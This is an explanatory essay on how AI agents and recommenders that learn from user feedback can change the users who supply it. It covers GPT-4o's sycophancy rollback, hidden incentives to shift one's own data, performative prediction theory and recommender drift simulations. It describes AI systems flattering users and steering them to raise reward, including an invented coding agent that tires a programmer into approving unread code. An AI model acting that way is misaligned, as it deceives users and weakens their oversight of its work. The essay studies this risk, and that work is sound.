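In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The episode isn't evidence that users adapted and the tests missed it, because the new model was in general use for only a few days and OpenAI has published no data on how individual users changed. In its second account, the company offers a simpler explanation, that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Users who had that preference and never changed would have produced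 the same reward.

The episode does show damping feedback, but it came from outside the training loop, when people complained and OpenAI reversed the update. If OpenAI had kept training on thumbs-up ratings, those ratings might not have corrected the model, since they had helped to cause the problem.

### When changing the user is the easiest way to score

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would heavily weight long-term user satisfaction. This makes sense if flattery pleases people at first and disappoints them later. It also creates a new problem, because a model rewarded over a long period can increase its reward by changing the person who gives the rewards.

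Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for each substantial change that a programmer approves and half a point for each trivial one. She reads carefully and approves 80 per cent of substantial changes, so the agent earns 80 points for submitting 100 of them. A second agent starts with 20 trivial changes and earns 10 points because she approves them all. She sees nothing go wrong, so she stops reading and approves 95 per cent of the next 80 changes, which are all substantial and earn another 76 points. The second agent earns 86 points in total, 6 more than the first, although its code is no better.

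If training scores each change separately, the second strategy has no advantage, because a substantial change at the start receives 0.8 points on average and a trivial one only 0.5. The strategy helps only if the agent gets credit for what the programmer does later.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems improve their performance through auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change that a system causes in its own input data. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to avoid crashes. But a news recommender that aims to predict clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and its developer probably wants only the first. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method doesn't lead the system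 to act on it.

To see when short-sighted training keeps the incentive hidden, they built a small game in which the learner's reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. Like the 20 trivial changes, cooperating gives up a little now to improve later conditions. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary learning methods nearly always did.

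The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves and so were less likely to be replaced. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

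Cooperation also arose without selection over time. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore all future rewards. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to cooperate when conditions are good. Q-learning can then credit the present action with the benefits of the previous one.

Both mechanisms have plausible counterparts in AI products, although Krueger and colleagues did not study any. A developer that compares versions on live users and keeps the winner is selecting among learners. In Meta's seven-day tests, each person stays with one version, so a version that makes its users keener early in the week gets credit for what they do later in the week. When a developer updates a model every five hours, the ratings come from people who have become used to almost the same model.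 Training on each rating separately would reduce the incentive to change users but would not reliably remove it.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits later from its own earlier actions. In the small game, this reduced cooperation to near its original level in most cases. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to assign versions by conversation rather than by person. This would also stop the developer from seeing how a version changes people, since everyone would have used every version.

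The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real people respond. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh with the same limitation, in which a recommender learned to polarise simulated users because polarised users were more profitable to serve.

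For language models, the evidence is thinner still. Williams and colleagues found no more harm when they rewarded their models over up to 10 steps than over one or two, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods would do. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would make each reward cover more of the agent's behaviour.

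An agent can also change its users without having an incentive to do so. In the invented example, the programmer's assistant asked too many questions because it was cautious, and she stopped reading them. Hiding the incentive would have prevented the assistant from learning to tire her on purpose, but its caution would still have tired her just as much.

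## The mathematics of a model that changes its own data

A developer may keep retraining an agent on users whom earlier versions have changed. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly people react to a change in the model, compared with how firmly the training objective holds the model in place. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, makes this comparison exact, though for much simpler models than a language-model agent.

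The term "performative prediction" comes from philosophy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something. A prediction can likewise change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends so many drivers down it that it jams.

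### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, a model has parameters θ, the data z come from a fixed distribution D, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on each example. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a distribution map D(θ), the data that a population produces once a developer deploys θ. They call a model's average loss on its own data its performative risk:

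PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because the model affects both the score and the data behind the score. Ordinary training adjusts only the first. The developer collects data from the current model, finds the best model for those data, deploys it and starts again, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

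A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected under it returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stable and optimal models can differ, and stability is much easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can test for stability by retraining once on the current model's data, whereas confirming optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

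### A worked example

Suppose θ measures how much an agent does without asking, where 0 means it always asks. Let z be how much independence a user seems to want, judged from what she approves. People get used to what they have, so the average z is 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is (z − θ)² + θ². The first term penalises a mismatch with what users seem to want, and the second penalises independence, because unrequested actions sometimes go wrong. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

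If the average z is m, the slope of the average loss is −2(m − θ) + 2θ. This is zero at θ = m/2, so training always sets θ to half of what users seem to want. If a developer trains on static users recorded while the agent always asked, then m = 1 and θ = 0.5.

Real users then adapt to the new agent. Their average rises to 1.25, so retraining gives θ = 0.625. The next rounds give 0.656 and 0.664, and the process converges to the stable model, where θ = (1 + 0.5θ)/2, or about 0.667.

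To find the optimal agent, the developer must include the users' response in the loss before minimising it. The average loss becomes (1 + 0.5θ − θ)² + θ², or (1 − 0.5θ)² + θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.4. The optimal agent is less independent than the one trained on static users because extra independence also raises what people expect.

The table compares four agents on three sets of users. It leaves out random variation between users, which would add the same amount to every entry.

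| Agent (θ) | Loss on static users, recorded at θ = 0 | Loss on its own users after they adapt | Loss on users adapted to the 0.667 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.667 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The 0.5 agent looks best in the static test, with a loss of 0.50, but its loss will be 0.81 once users adapt. The forecast is far off, yet choosing this agent does little harm, since the 0.4 agent is better by only about 0.01. Retraining does more harm. Each round improves the agent on the latest data, but over successive rounds the loss after users adapt rises from 0.81 to 0.89. A developer who has reached 0.667 can't see this, because the 0.667 agent beats every alternative on the data she has. For this reason, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares its short title with the founding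 paper, compares stable models to echo chambers.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split performative risk into a part that a static test measures and a part that it misses:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on the current data + change in that loss once people respond to θ

For the 0.5 agent, this is 0.50 + 0.31. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the first term "learning" and lowering the second "steering." The news recommender in Krueger and colleagues' example can do either.

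### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols measure different parts of the loop:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one set into the other. In the worked example, everyone's z shifts by 0.5 for each unit of θ, so ε is 0.5.
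- β is the sensitivity of training to the data. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. The slope here is 4θ − 2z, so β is 2.
- γ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises on either side of its minimum. A loss with γ above zero everywhere is strongly convex, with one lowest point and no flat stretches around it. Here γ is 4.

The condition is therefore ε < 2, which the example meets easily. (The original theorem defines β more broadly, in a way that makes it 4 here and guarantees convergence only for ε below 1.)

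The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Their data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the slope of the loss at any point differs by at most εβ times that distance. At the best model for φ's data, the slope on φ's data is zero, so the slope on θ's data is at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ. Strong convexity makes that slope at least γ times the distance to the best model for θ's data. The two retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and φ. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

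In the worked example the ratio is 0.25, and the distance to the stable model falls from 0.667 to 0.167, 0.042 and 0.010. The ratio also plays the part of g in the first section. An agent trained on static users moves by d = 0.5, and 0.5/(1 − 0.25) is 0.667. The ratio has no sign, however, while users' reactions can either amplify or damp a change. Replacing 0.5θ in the users' response with bθ shows the difference:

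| Users' response (b) | Successive models, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.656, 0.664 | Settles at 0.667 |
| −1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.313 | Settles at 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1.25, 2.38, 4.06 | Grows without limit |
| −3 | 0.5, −0.25, 0.88, −0.81 | Swings more and more widely |

With b = −1, people want less independence the more they get, and the static test overstates the final change by half. With b = 3 or −3, the condition fails. Real settings have limits, so an agent in the third row would get stuck at its maximum, and one in the fourth would keep jumping back and forth. The fourth agent jumps because each version overcorrects for the last, but a developer watching it might blame unstable training or fickle users.

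The condition also requires people to respond smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 1 if θ is below a half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and θ. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Something similar could happen if users ignore an agent's oversteps up to a point and then start reading everything. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example from Wisconsin, where schools offered extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off, and actual graduation rates jumped at that point.

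### How much of the response a short test catches

The distribution map assumes that people respond to a new model fully and at once. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on people's previous behaviour as well. In one of their examples, the population closes a fraction c of the remaining gap in each period:

dₜ = (1 − c)dₜ₋₁ + cD(θₜ)

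Here dₜ is the data at time t, and D(θₜ) is what people would eventually do if the developer kept that model. If the model stays the same for n periods, people complete 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ of the shift. If c is 10 per cent a week, they complete 34 per cent in four weeks, 72 per cent in twelve and 94 per cent in twenty-six.

In the worked example, the 0.5 agent's loss would be 0.50 on release, 0.59 after four weeks and 0.79 after twenty-six, approaching 0.81. A four-week trial with real people would show the direction of the behavioural shift and about a third of its size. A simulation with static users would show no shift, even over ten simulated years.

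Retraining during the test slows the whole process, because each new model moves the point that people are adapting towards. If the developer retrains every week, the agent moves about 27 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 0.667 in four weeks and 87 per cent in twenty-six.

How long a test needs to be depends on c, which probably differs between habits. If people closed half the gap every day, a one-week trial would catch 99 per cent of the change. Hired testers' refusals fell at least that fast within a single session, if the fall was real. A short test with real people is a good guide to such habits, despite the common objection that drift takes months. That objection is much stronger for habits that change by 10 per cent a week.

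A developer can estimate the final shift from a short test if the response follows this formula. When c is 10 per cent, the second four weeks add 66 per cent as much change as the first four, and the developer can calculate the final shift from these two changes. But the estimate is sensitive to measurement error. If she overestimates the second change by a tenth, her forecast of the final shift is about 24 per cent too high.

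It also fails if some people respond late. Brown and colleagues model a population in which different groups react to models from different rounds, because news of a change takes longer to reach some of them. Suppose half of an agent's users adapt in the first week and the other half only after two months, when they first trust it with important work. A four-week test would show a quick change and then a flat line, so adaptation would seem complete when only half the users had adapted.

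A model's accuracy can also level off before the model settles. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who react to a bank's model, using credit records of 18,357 people and an assumed rule for how applicants respond. Unless the response was very strong, accuracy was high long before the models stopped changing, so a tester who tracked only accuracy would have stopped too early.

Retraining can also become less stable when new data depend on previous data. If a change of one unit in either the model or the previous data moves the new data by at most ε, Brown and colleagues' condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. They give an example with β = γ in which retraining fails for any ε above 1/2, although the original condition would require only ε < 1. If ε is 1 or more, the population can keep alternating between two patterns even if the model never changes.

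### When reliance and skill change together

So far the users' response has had one final destination for each model. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a case with two. In their model the AI never changes, but its user does, in both her skill at the task, s, and the share of tasks that she hands to the AI, p. All the quantities run from 0 to 1 except two rates:

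ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, her skill rises when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, a is the AI's skill and (1 − s)² is her expected loss when she works alone. She delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

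If p never changes, her skill always settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, someone who delegates 30 per cent of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and someone who delegates 40 per cent ends up with 0.43, so similar habits lead to similar outcomes.

When p responds to performance, the system has two stable equilibria, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with full delegation and no skill. A curve separates the starting positions that lead to each. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, it passes through a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third. If two people start with a skill of 0.5, one who initially delegates 30 per cent ends up fully skilled, while one who initially delegates 40 per cent ends up fully dependent. A simulated user with fixed delegation would not show this divergence, and an average over real users could hide it too.

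Early results can also be misleading. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 per cent of her tasks starts with an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, from some point on, do worse than if she had never used it. This gap eventually closes for people who become fully skilled, because the AI only delayed their practice, but it is permanent for those who become dependent. With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to dependence, and in the paper's simulations, using the AI also looked like an improvement for longer.

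Much of this follows from the model's assumption that, without AI, everyone's skill rises to 1 (perfect performance), while the AI's stays below 1. A person working alone must therefore eventually overtake the AI. If the AI is better at the task than people ever become, delegating the task may not lower the quality of the work, and the harm would come from losing the ability to check it. The invented programmer is closer to that case, since she needs to check the agent's code but not to write it.

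Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative and did not fit it to human behaviour. They also tried other versions, including one in which people learn from the AI's output. Dependent users then kept some skill, but the two resting points remained. The model supports the narrow conclusion that a gradual change in reliance can produce sharply different outcomes, and that early performance may not reveal which outcome is coming. It is not evidence that real people divide at 30 or 40 per cent.

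### What happens when people react strongly

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when users react too strongly for the original theorem to apply, no general method for finding a stable model is likely to be efficient, even one more sophisticated than plain retraining. Once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to high precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which most computer scientists expect has no efficient solution. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the response is linear. The difficulty comes from having many interacting parameters. The worked example has only one parameter, so although a response of b = 3 makes retraining diverge, simple algebra still finds the stable point at −1.

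Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by changing what counts as a solution. They let the developer use a mixture, which means picking one of many models at random each time. They prove that an equal mixture of all the models deployed by a no-regret algorithm becomes stable, however people respond. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm deployed, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret shrink to zero. The theorem needs losses that stay within fixed limits, and the standard no-regret algorithms also need a convex loss.

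In the case that alternated between 1 and 0, retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch makes the models approach a half, which is also the optimal answer. This suggests that a developer who keeps old data may avoid some of the swings caused by training only on the newest users' data. However, a company that replaces each version with the next is not using the mixture that the theorem covers.

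The result also covers people whose behaviour depends on every model they have used before, but its guarantee is limited because it compares the deployed models with alternatives on the data that the deployed models produced. A different agent might have kept its users attentive, and data from inattentive users can't show that.

The number of deployments matters too, since each one takes time and exposes people to another version. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number needed to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. They also prove that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. This bound is far too large to be useful for a language model with billions of parameters, but it could help a developer who adjusts only a few settings, such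 as how often the agent asks questions.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining ends up learning. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a stable signal q, which doesn't depend on the model, and b times the model's own prediction. Training with squared loss and a penalty of weight k on large predictions gives

next prediction = (q + b × current prediction)/(1 + k)

The worked example is a case of this formula, with q = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 1. Retraining converges if b lies between −(1 + k) and 1 + k, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any fixed response. With b = 3, the model grows without bound when k = 1 but converges to 0.333 when k = 5.

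The final prediction is q/(1 + k − b). If b is the same for every item, all the stable signals are multiplied by the same number, which changes their size but not their order. In Hardt's example, 90 per cent of a click comes from where the platform displays an item and 10 per cent from the item's quality, yet repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. If two items have qualities of 1 and 2 and the first model has them the wrong way round, then with q at a tenth of quality, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the seventh round of retraining puts them in the right order.

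This is a serious argument against the fear that feedback must move a system further and further from what people want. It depends on q staying constant and b being similar across items. If people react more strongly to some items than to others, the final order can be wrong. A stable signal can also be a bad one, since a lasting taste for flattery would persist through retraining as well as a lasting taste for accuracy would.

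Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained on a mixture of human text and their own output. If half of each new training set is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text halves every round. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the gap still closes, but much more slowly. Both results assume that the model doesn't affect the human text. That assumption may fail for messages from people who have used an agent for a year, because those messages show how people write to that agent.

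### How well the theory fits language-model agents

The first convergence theorem does not apply to language models as they stand because it needs a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a large neural network, viewed as a function of its weights, has many separate low points. Perdomo and colleagues show that the assumption matters even for a single parameter. In their example, the loss is linear in θ, outcomes are proportional to θ, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however weakly users respond. Farina and Perdomo note that two of the most common losses, squared loss and log loss, also fail the condition unless the developer adds a penalty. An agent's retraining may still settle, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

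The theory might fit better if θ stood for the agent's behaviour instead of its weights. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) argue that people usually react to a simple summary of a model, such as a credit score, because they never see its parameters. For a coding agent, the summary might be how often it asks questions, how often it is wrong and how long it takes. It is much easier to study how people respond to these three numbers than to billions of weights. Even so, Izzo and colleagues point out that one deployment doesn't reveal a model's long-run loss if people adapt gradually.

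The distribution map is also unknown. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a population responds according to a fixed rule, or to determine how sensitive that rule is, so they treat their guarantees as conditional. For agents, the rule may not be fixed, because deadlines and holidays also change how people respond. If an agent keeps notes on each user, the process that rewrites those notes may not minimise any loss. The section "Experiments that can measure the effect of user adaptation" covers ways to estimate people's responses from data.

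Estimates from current users may not hold for future ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model that learns from an app's existing users will work for everyone who might use it, when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail. This could happen to an agent if the users who stay are the ones who have learned to work around its faults.

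Finally, stability doesn't make a model good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and people react weakly, but Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which a stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Suppose the programmer's assistant never asks her anything and she approves everything unread. A developer who trains on approvals will find nothing to improve, so the assistant is stable. Because no agent can get more than 100 per cent approval, it is also performatively optimal by that measure.

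Aiming for the optimum instead of stability would therefore not protect her, because it rewards steering. Aiming for the optimum did some good in the worked example, but only because the loss included a penalty for independence, so the optimal agent held back.

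## What recommender models show about assumed user behaviour

Performative prediction treats the users' response as an unknown function, but researchers who simulate recommender systems have had to specify one. A recommender system decides which films, songs, products or posts to show someone. It records what she clicks, buys or rates, and its developer regularly retrains it on those records, which creates much the same feedback loop as an agent that learns from use. Researchers have simulated this loop for years under many different assumptions, which makes recommenders the closest well-studied case to such agents. Their conclusions often depend more on what they assumed about users than on the recommender.

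### A simulation in which tastes never change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. Each item has a fixed value between 0 and 1 for each user, depending on how well its attributes match her tastes. She can judge about 98 per cent of that value before choosing. The recommender has access only to her choices, not to the value.

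In each round, new items appear, the recommender ranks items for each user, and she picks one that she hasn't had before. Her choice is the item with the highest score:

score = n^(−0.8) × P

Here, n is the item's place in the ranking and P is the part of its value that she can judge in advance. An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the item in first place for her to prefer it, so both the ranking and her own taste affect what she picks.

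The researchers compared four common ways of ranking items. Popularity ranking recommends whatever is chosen most, content filtering matches items' attributes to the user's past choices, social filtering relies on what the user's friends chose, and matrix factorisation infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from everybody's choices. They also included a random ranking and an ideal one based on the true values. In one version of the experiment, they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and observed it for another 50. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

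To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the person the system considered most similar to her and calculated their Jaccard index, the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and share 20, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. Because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, the researchers subtracted the index the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations. They measured utility as the value users got from their choices, again relative to the ideal.

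When the systems were trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With constant retraining, every system except the random one made users' choices more similar than their tastes justified, and this excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less value than others tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

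Comparing the two versions may overstate the effect of retraining. The system trained only once could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users never chose the same item twice. Its best suggestions gradually ran out, so its influence would have faded even if retraining were harmless.

### Drift in the record and drift in the person

Chaney and colleagues fixed users' tastes at the start of their simulation. The users chose differently because they saw different lists, and the recommender then learned from those choices as if they reflected taste alone.

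Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, make this distinction outright. They started from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people on the MovieLens website. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender produced a list for every user, the program added some of the recommended films to her profile with an estimated rating, and the recommender retrained on the result. If a record of D ratings gains K new ones, and the recommended films are more popular than the recorded ones by an average of θ, the average popularity in the record rises by

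Kθ / (D + K)

Suppose a profile has 100 films and gains ten that each have 200 more viewers than the profile's average. That average then rises by about 18 viewers, and the next list is based on this more popular profile.

Over the 20 rounds, the genre mix in users' profiles moved further and further from where it began. The profiles of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, moved further than men's and came to resemble those of the male-dominated population. Mansoury and colleagues point out that this was a change in the system's representation of people's preferences, not in the preferences themselves.

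The simulation also makes this drift easy to produce, because the chance that a viewer accepts a film depends only on its place in the list, not on whether she likes the genre. Viewers with firm tastes would slow the drift, as the users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation partly do.

These results show that using static users in a drift experiment does not remove every feedback loop. A system that influences which evidence it collects can build an inaccurate picture of a person who never changes. For example, an assistant that proposes only small edits to a static programmer will collect approvals of small edits, and its notes may come to describe someone who wants nothing else. This loop is part of d, the drift with an unchanging user in the first section's model. A developer can therefore find it with static users, provided the simulation lets the agent's behaviour determine what enters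 its memory or training data.

### When exposure strengthens interest

Other researchers let taste itself move. In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance that she clicks on it is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). After the system shows her the item, her interest changes as follows:

μ becomes μ + δ if she clicks, and μ − δ if she doesn't

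If c is the chance of a click, the average change in her interest is δ(2c − 1). When δ is positive, her interest in an item tends to grow if she is even slightly more likely than not to click on it, which makes the next click more likely, and tends to fall if she is less likely than not to click. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions of this kind, interest eventually grows or falls without limit if the system keeps showing the item.

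They call this change in the user an echo chamber, and the system's narrowing of what it shows a filter bubble. In their simulations, the fastest runaway came from a recommender that knew how quickly interest in each item would grow and always showed the fastest-growing ones. A recommender that knew users' current interests exactly caused the second fastest. Random recommendations also caused runaway, though slowly, because it came from how users were assumed to behave. They suggest continually adding new items as a protection, so that the system doesn't have to show any one of them indefinitely.

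A negative δ would reverse the result. Each click would make the user slightly less interested, and under the same formula she would move back towards indifference.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also study reinforcement but keep interest within limits. They describe a person's taste as a list of numbers p, one for each attribute, and an item as a similar list q. Both have length 1, so her liking for the item, p·q, lies between −1 and 1. After the system shows her the item, her taste becomes

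p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it. If she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

With η at 0.1, someone whose liking for an item starts at 0.1 reaches 0.70 after 24 showings and more than 0.99 after 50. Someone who starts at −0.1 ends up disliking the item just as strongly. A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by finding anything a person mildly likes and showing it to her repeatedly. (The section "How changed users alter the training signal" covers when training rewards this.) Dean and Morgenstern think keeping people's tastes roughly where they started is a better goal, and show how a recommender can do this by mixing items, if its selection is varied enough.

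### When exposure causes boredom

A person may also enjoy a song less each time she hears it. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Leaving out random variation, the rule is:

enjoyment = b − λs

s becomes γ(s + 1) after a showing and γs after a rest

Here, b is her enjoyment when the item is fresh, λ is how strongly satiation reduces it, and γ, below 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. If b is 3, λ is 1 and γ is 0.5, her enjoyment over four showings in a row is 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and it approaches 2 with further repeats. Each step without the item then halves the loss in enjoyment.

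A greedy recommender always shows whatever the person would enjoy most at that moment. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, it could settle on one item and drive her taste towards it. In Leqi and colleagues' model, it cycles through all the items if they are equally good and equally tiring, and the paper proves that no other order gives more total enjoyment. The recommender narrows her choices in one model and varies them in the other because the models differ on whether seeing an item makes her enjoy it more or less, so neither result shows much about greedy recommenders in general.

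Experiments suggest that exposure can either raise or lower how much people like something. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which each extra look at pictures of invented products raised ratings of their shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments were short and used different materials and measures, so they can't show which effect would dominate over months on a real service.

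Curmei and colleagues turned three effects from psychology into update rules and ran them with the same recommenders. In the table, p is the user's taste, v is the item shown and γ is how fast that taste changes.

| Assumed effect | Change in taste after each item | Outcome with a greedy recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what is familiar | γ(v − p) | Taste settles on one item |
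| Operant conditioning: people return to what was better than expected | Towards v after a pleasant surprise and towards −v after an unpleasant one, by an amount that depends on the size of the surprise | Interest builds, collapses and builds again |
| Hedonic adaptation: people return to their usual state | γ(baseline − p) | Taste returns to the baseline, whatever the system shows |

None of these rules lets interest grow forever. Curmei and colleagues criticise models that do, because nobody develops unlimited interest in one kind of content. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) reports that certain kinds of noise in people's interests prevent runaway growth even when the system has a limited set of items. An unbounded model may still correctly describe how interests first change, but researchers shouldn't use it to predict where those interests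 will end up.

The choice of rule can also change which recommender looks better. Curmei and colleagues compared a standard method with a variant that recommends only items in the direction the user's taste seems to be moving. With static users, the variant gave a worse combination of engagement and variety. With users who followed the mere-exposure rule, it did better on both, because it shifted their tastes and so led them to consume more kinds of content. A developer would therefore reject the variant after testing it on static users, but would probably adopt it after testing it on the responsive ones. Adopting it isn't necessarily the better choice, since the variant scored higher by changing people's preferences, as it was designed to do.

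Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to data from a working service, and they know of no psychological evidence for the repeated build-up and collapse in their second model. Their results are a good reason to try several rules before trusting any conclusion, but a developer needs evidence from real users to know which rule is right (see "What long experiments on real platforms found").

### More variety for each person and less for everyone

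Later simulations use real purchase records to make their users more realistic. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulates two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated shopper follows the recommender with probability η. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of options, of which 40 per cent are items popular with everyone, 40 per cent are items she has often bought before, and 20 per cent are new to her.

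The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. As η rose from 0 to 1, the average shopper's coefficient fell by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, so individual purchases became more evenly spread. But for most recommenders, purchases across the whole population became more concentrated. Both can happen if shoppers all add the same popular items to their usual purchases.

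Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender. Their average similarity rose by 110 per cent with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and fell by as much as 33 per cent with NeuMF, which was the most accurate.

A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening and looked at what happened during each run as well as at the end. Runs with higher η still tended to end with more individual variety, though for shopping the difference was small and some recommenders did not follow the pattern. But individual variety fell month after month within every run, so the paper calls the apparent increase illusory.

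The fall in variety over time doesn't show that the recommender caused it, because variety also fell when η was 0 and nobody followed a recommendation. The simulated shoppers' own habit of returning to popular and previously bought items could produce the decline. The recommender's effect is the difference at the same date between runs with and without its influence, and by that measure it often increased individual variety. At least in this simulation, most of the fall over time would have happened without the recommender.

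These shoppers are more responsive than those in the earlier simulations, since a recommended purchase can affect what they later choose for themselves. But their trust, which may be the most important habit for an agent's user, stays fixed. Because η never changes, a shopper who follows 80 per cent of recommendations keeps doing so whether the last ten were excellent or useless.

### Whether feedback is the cause

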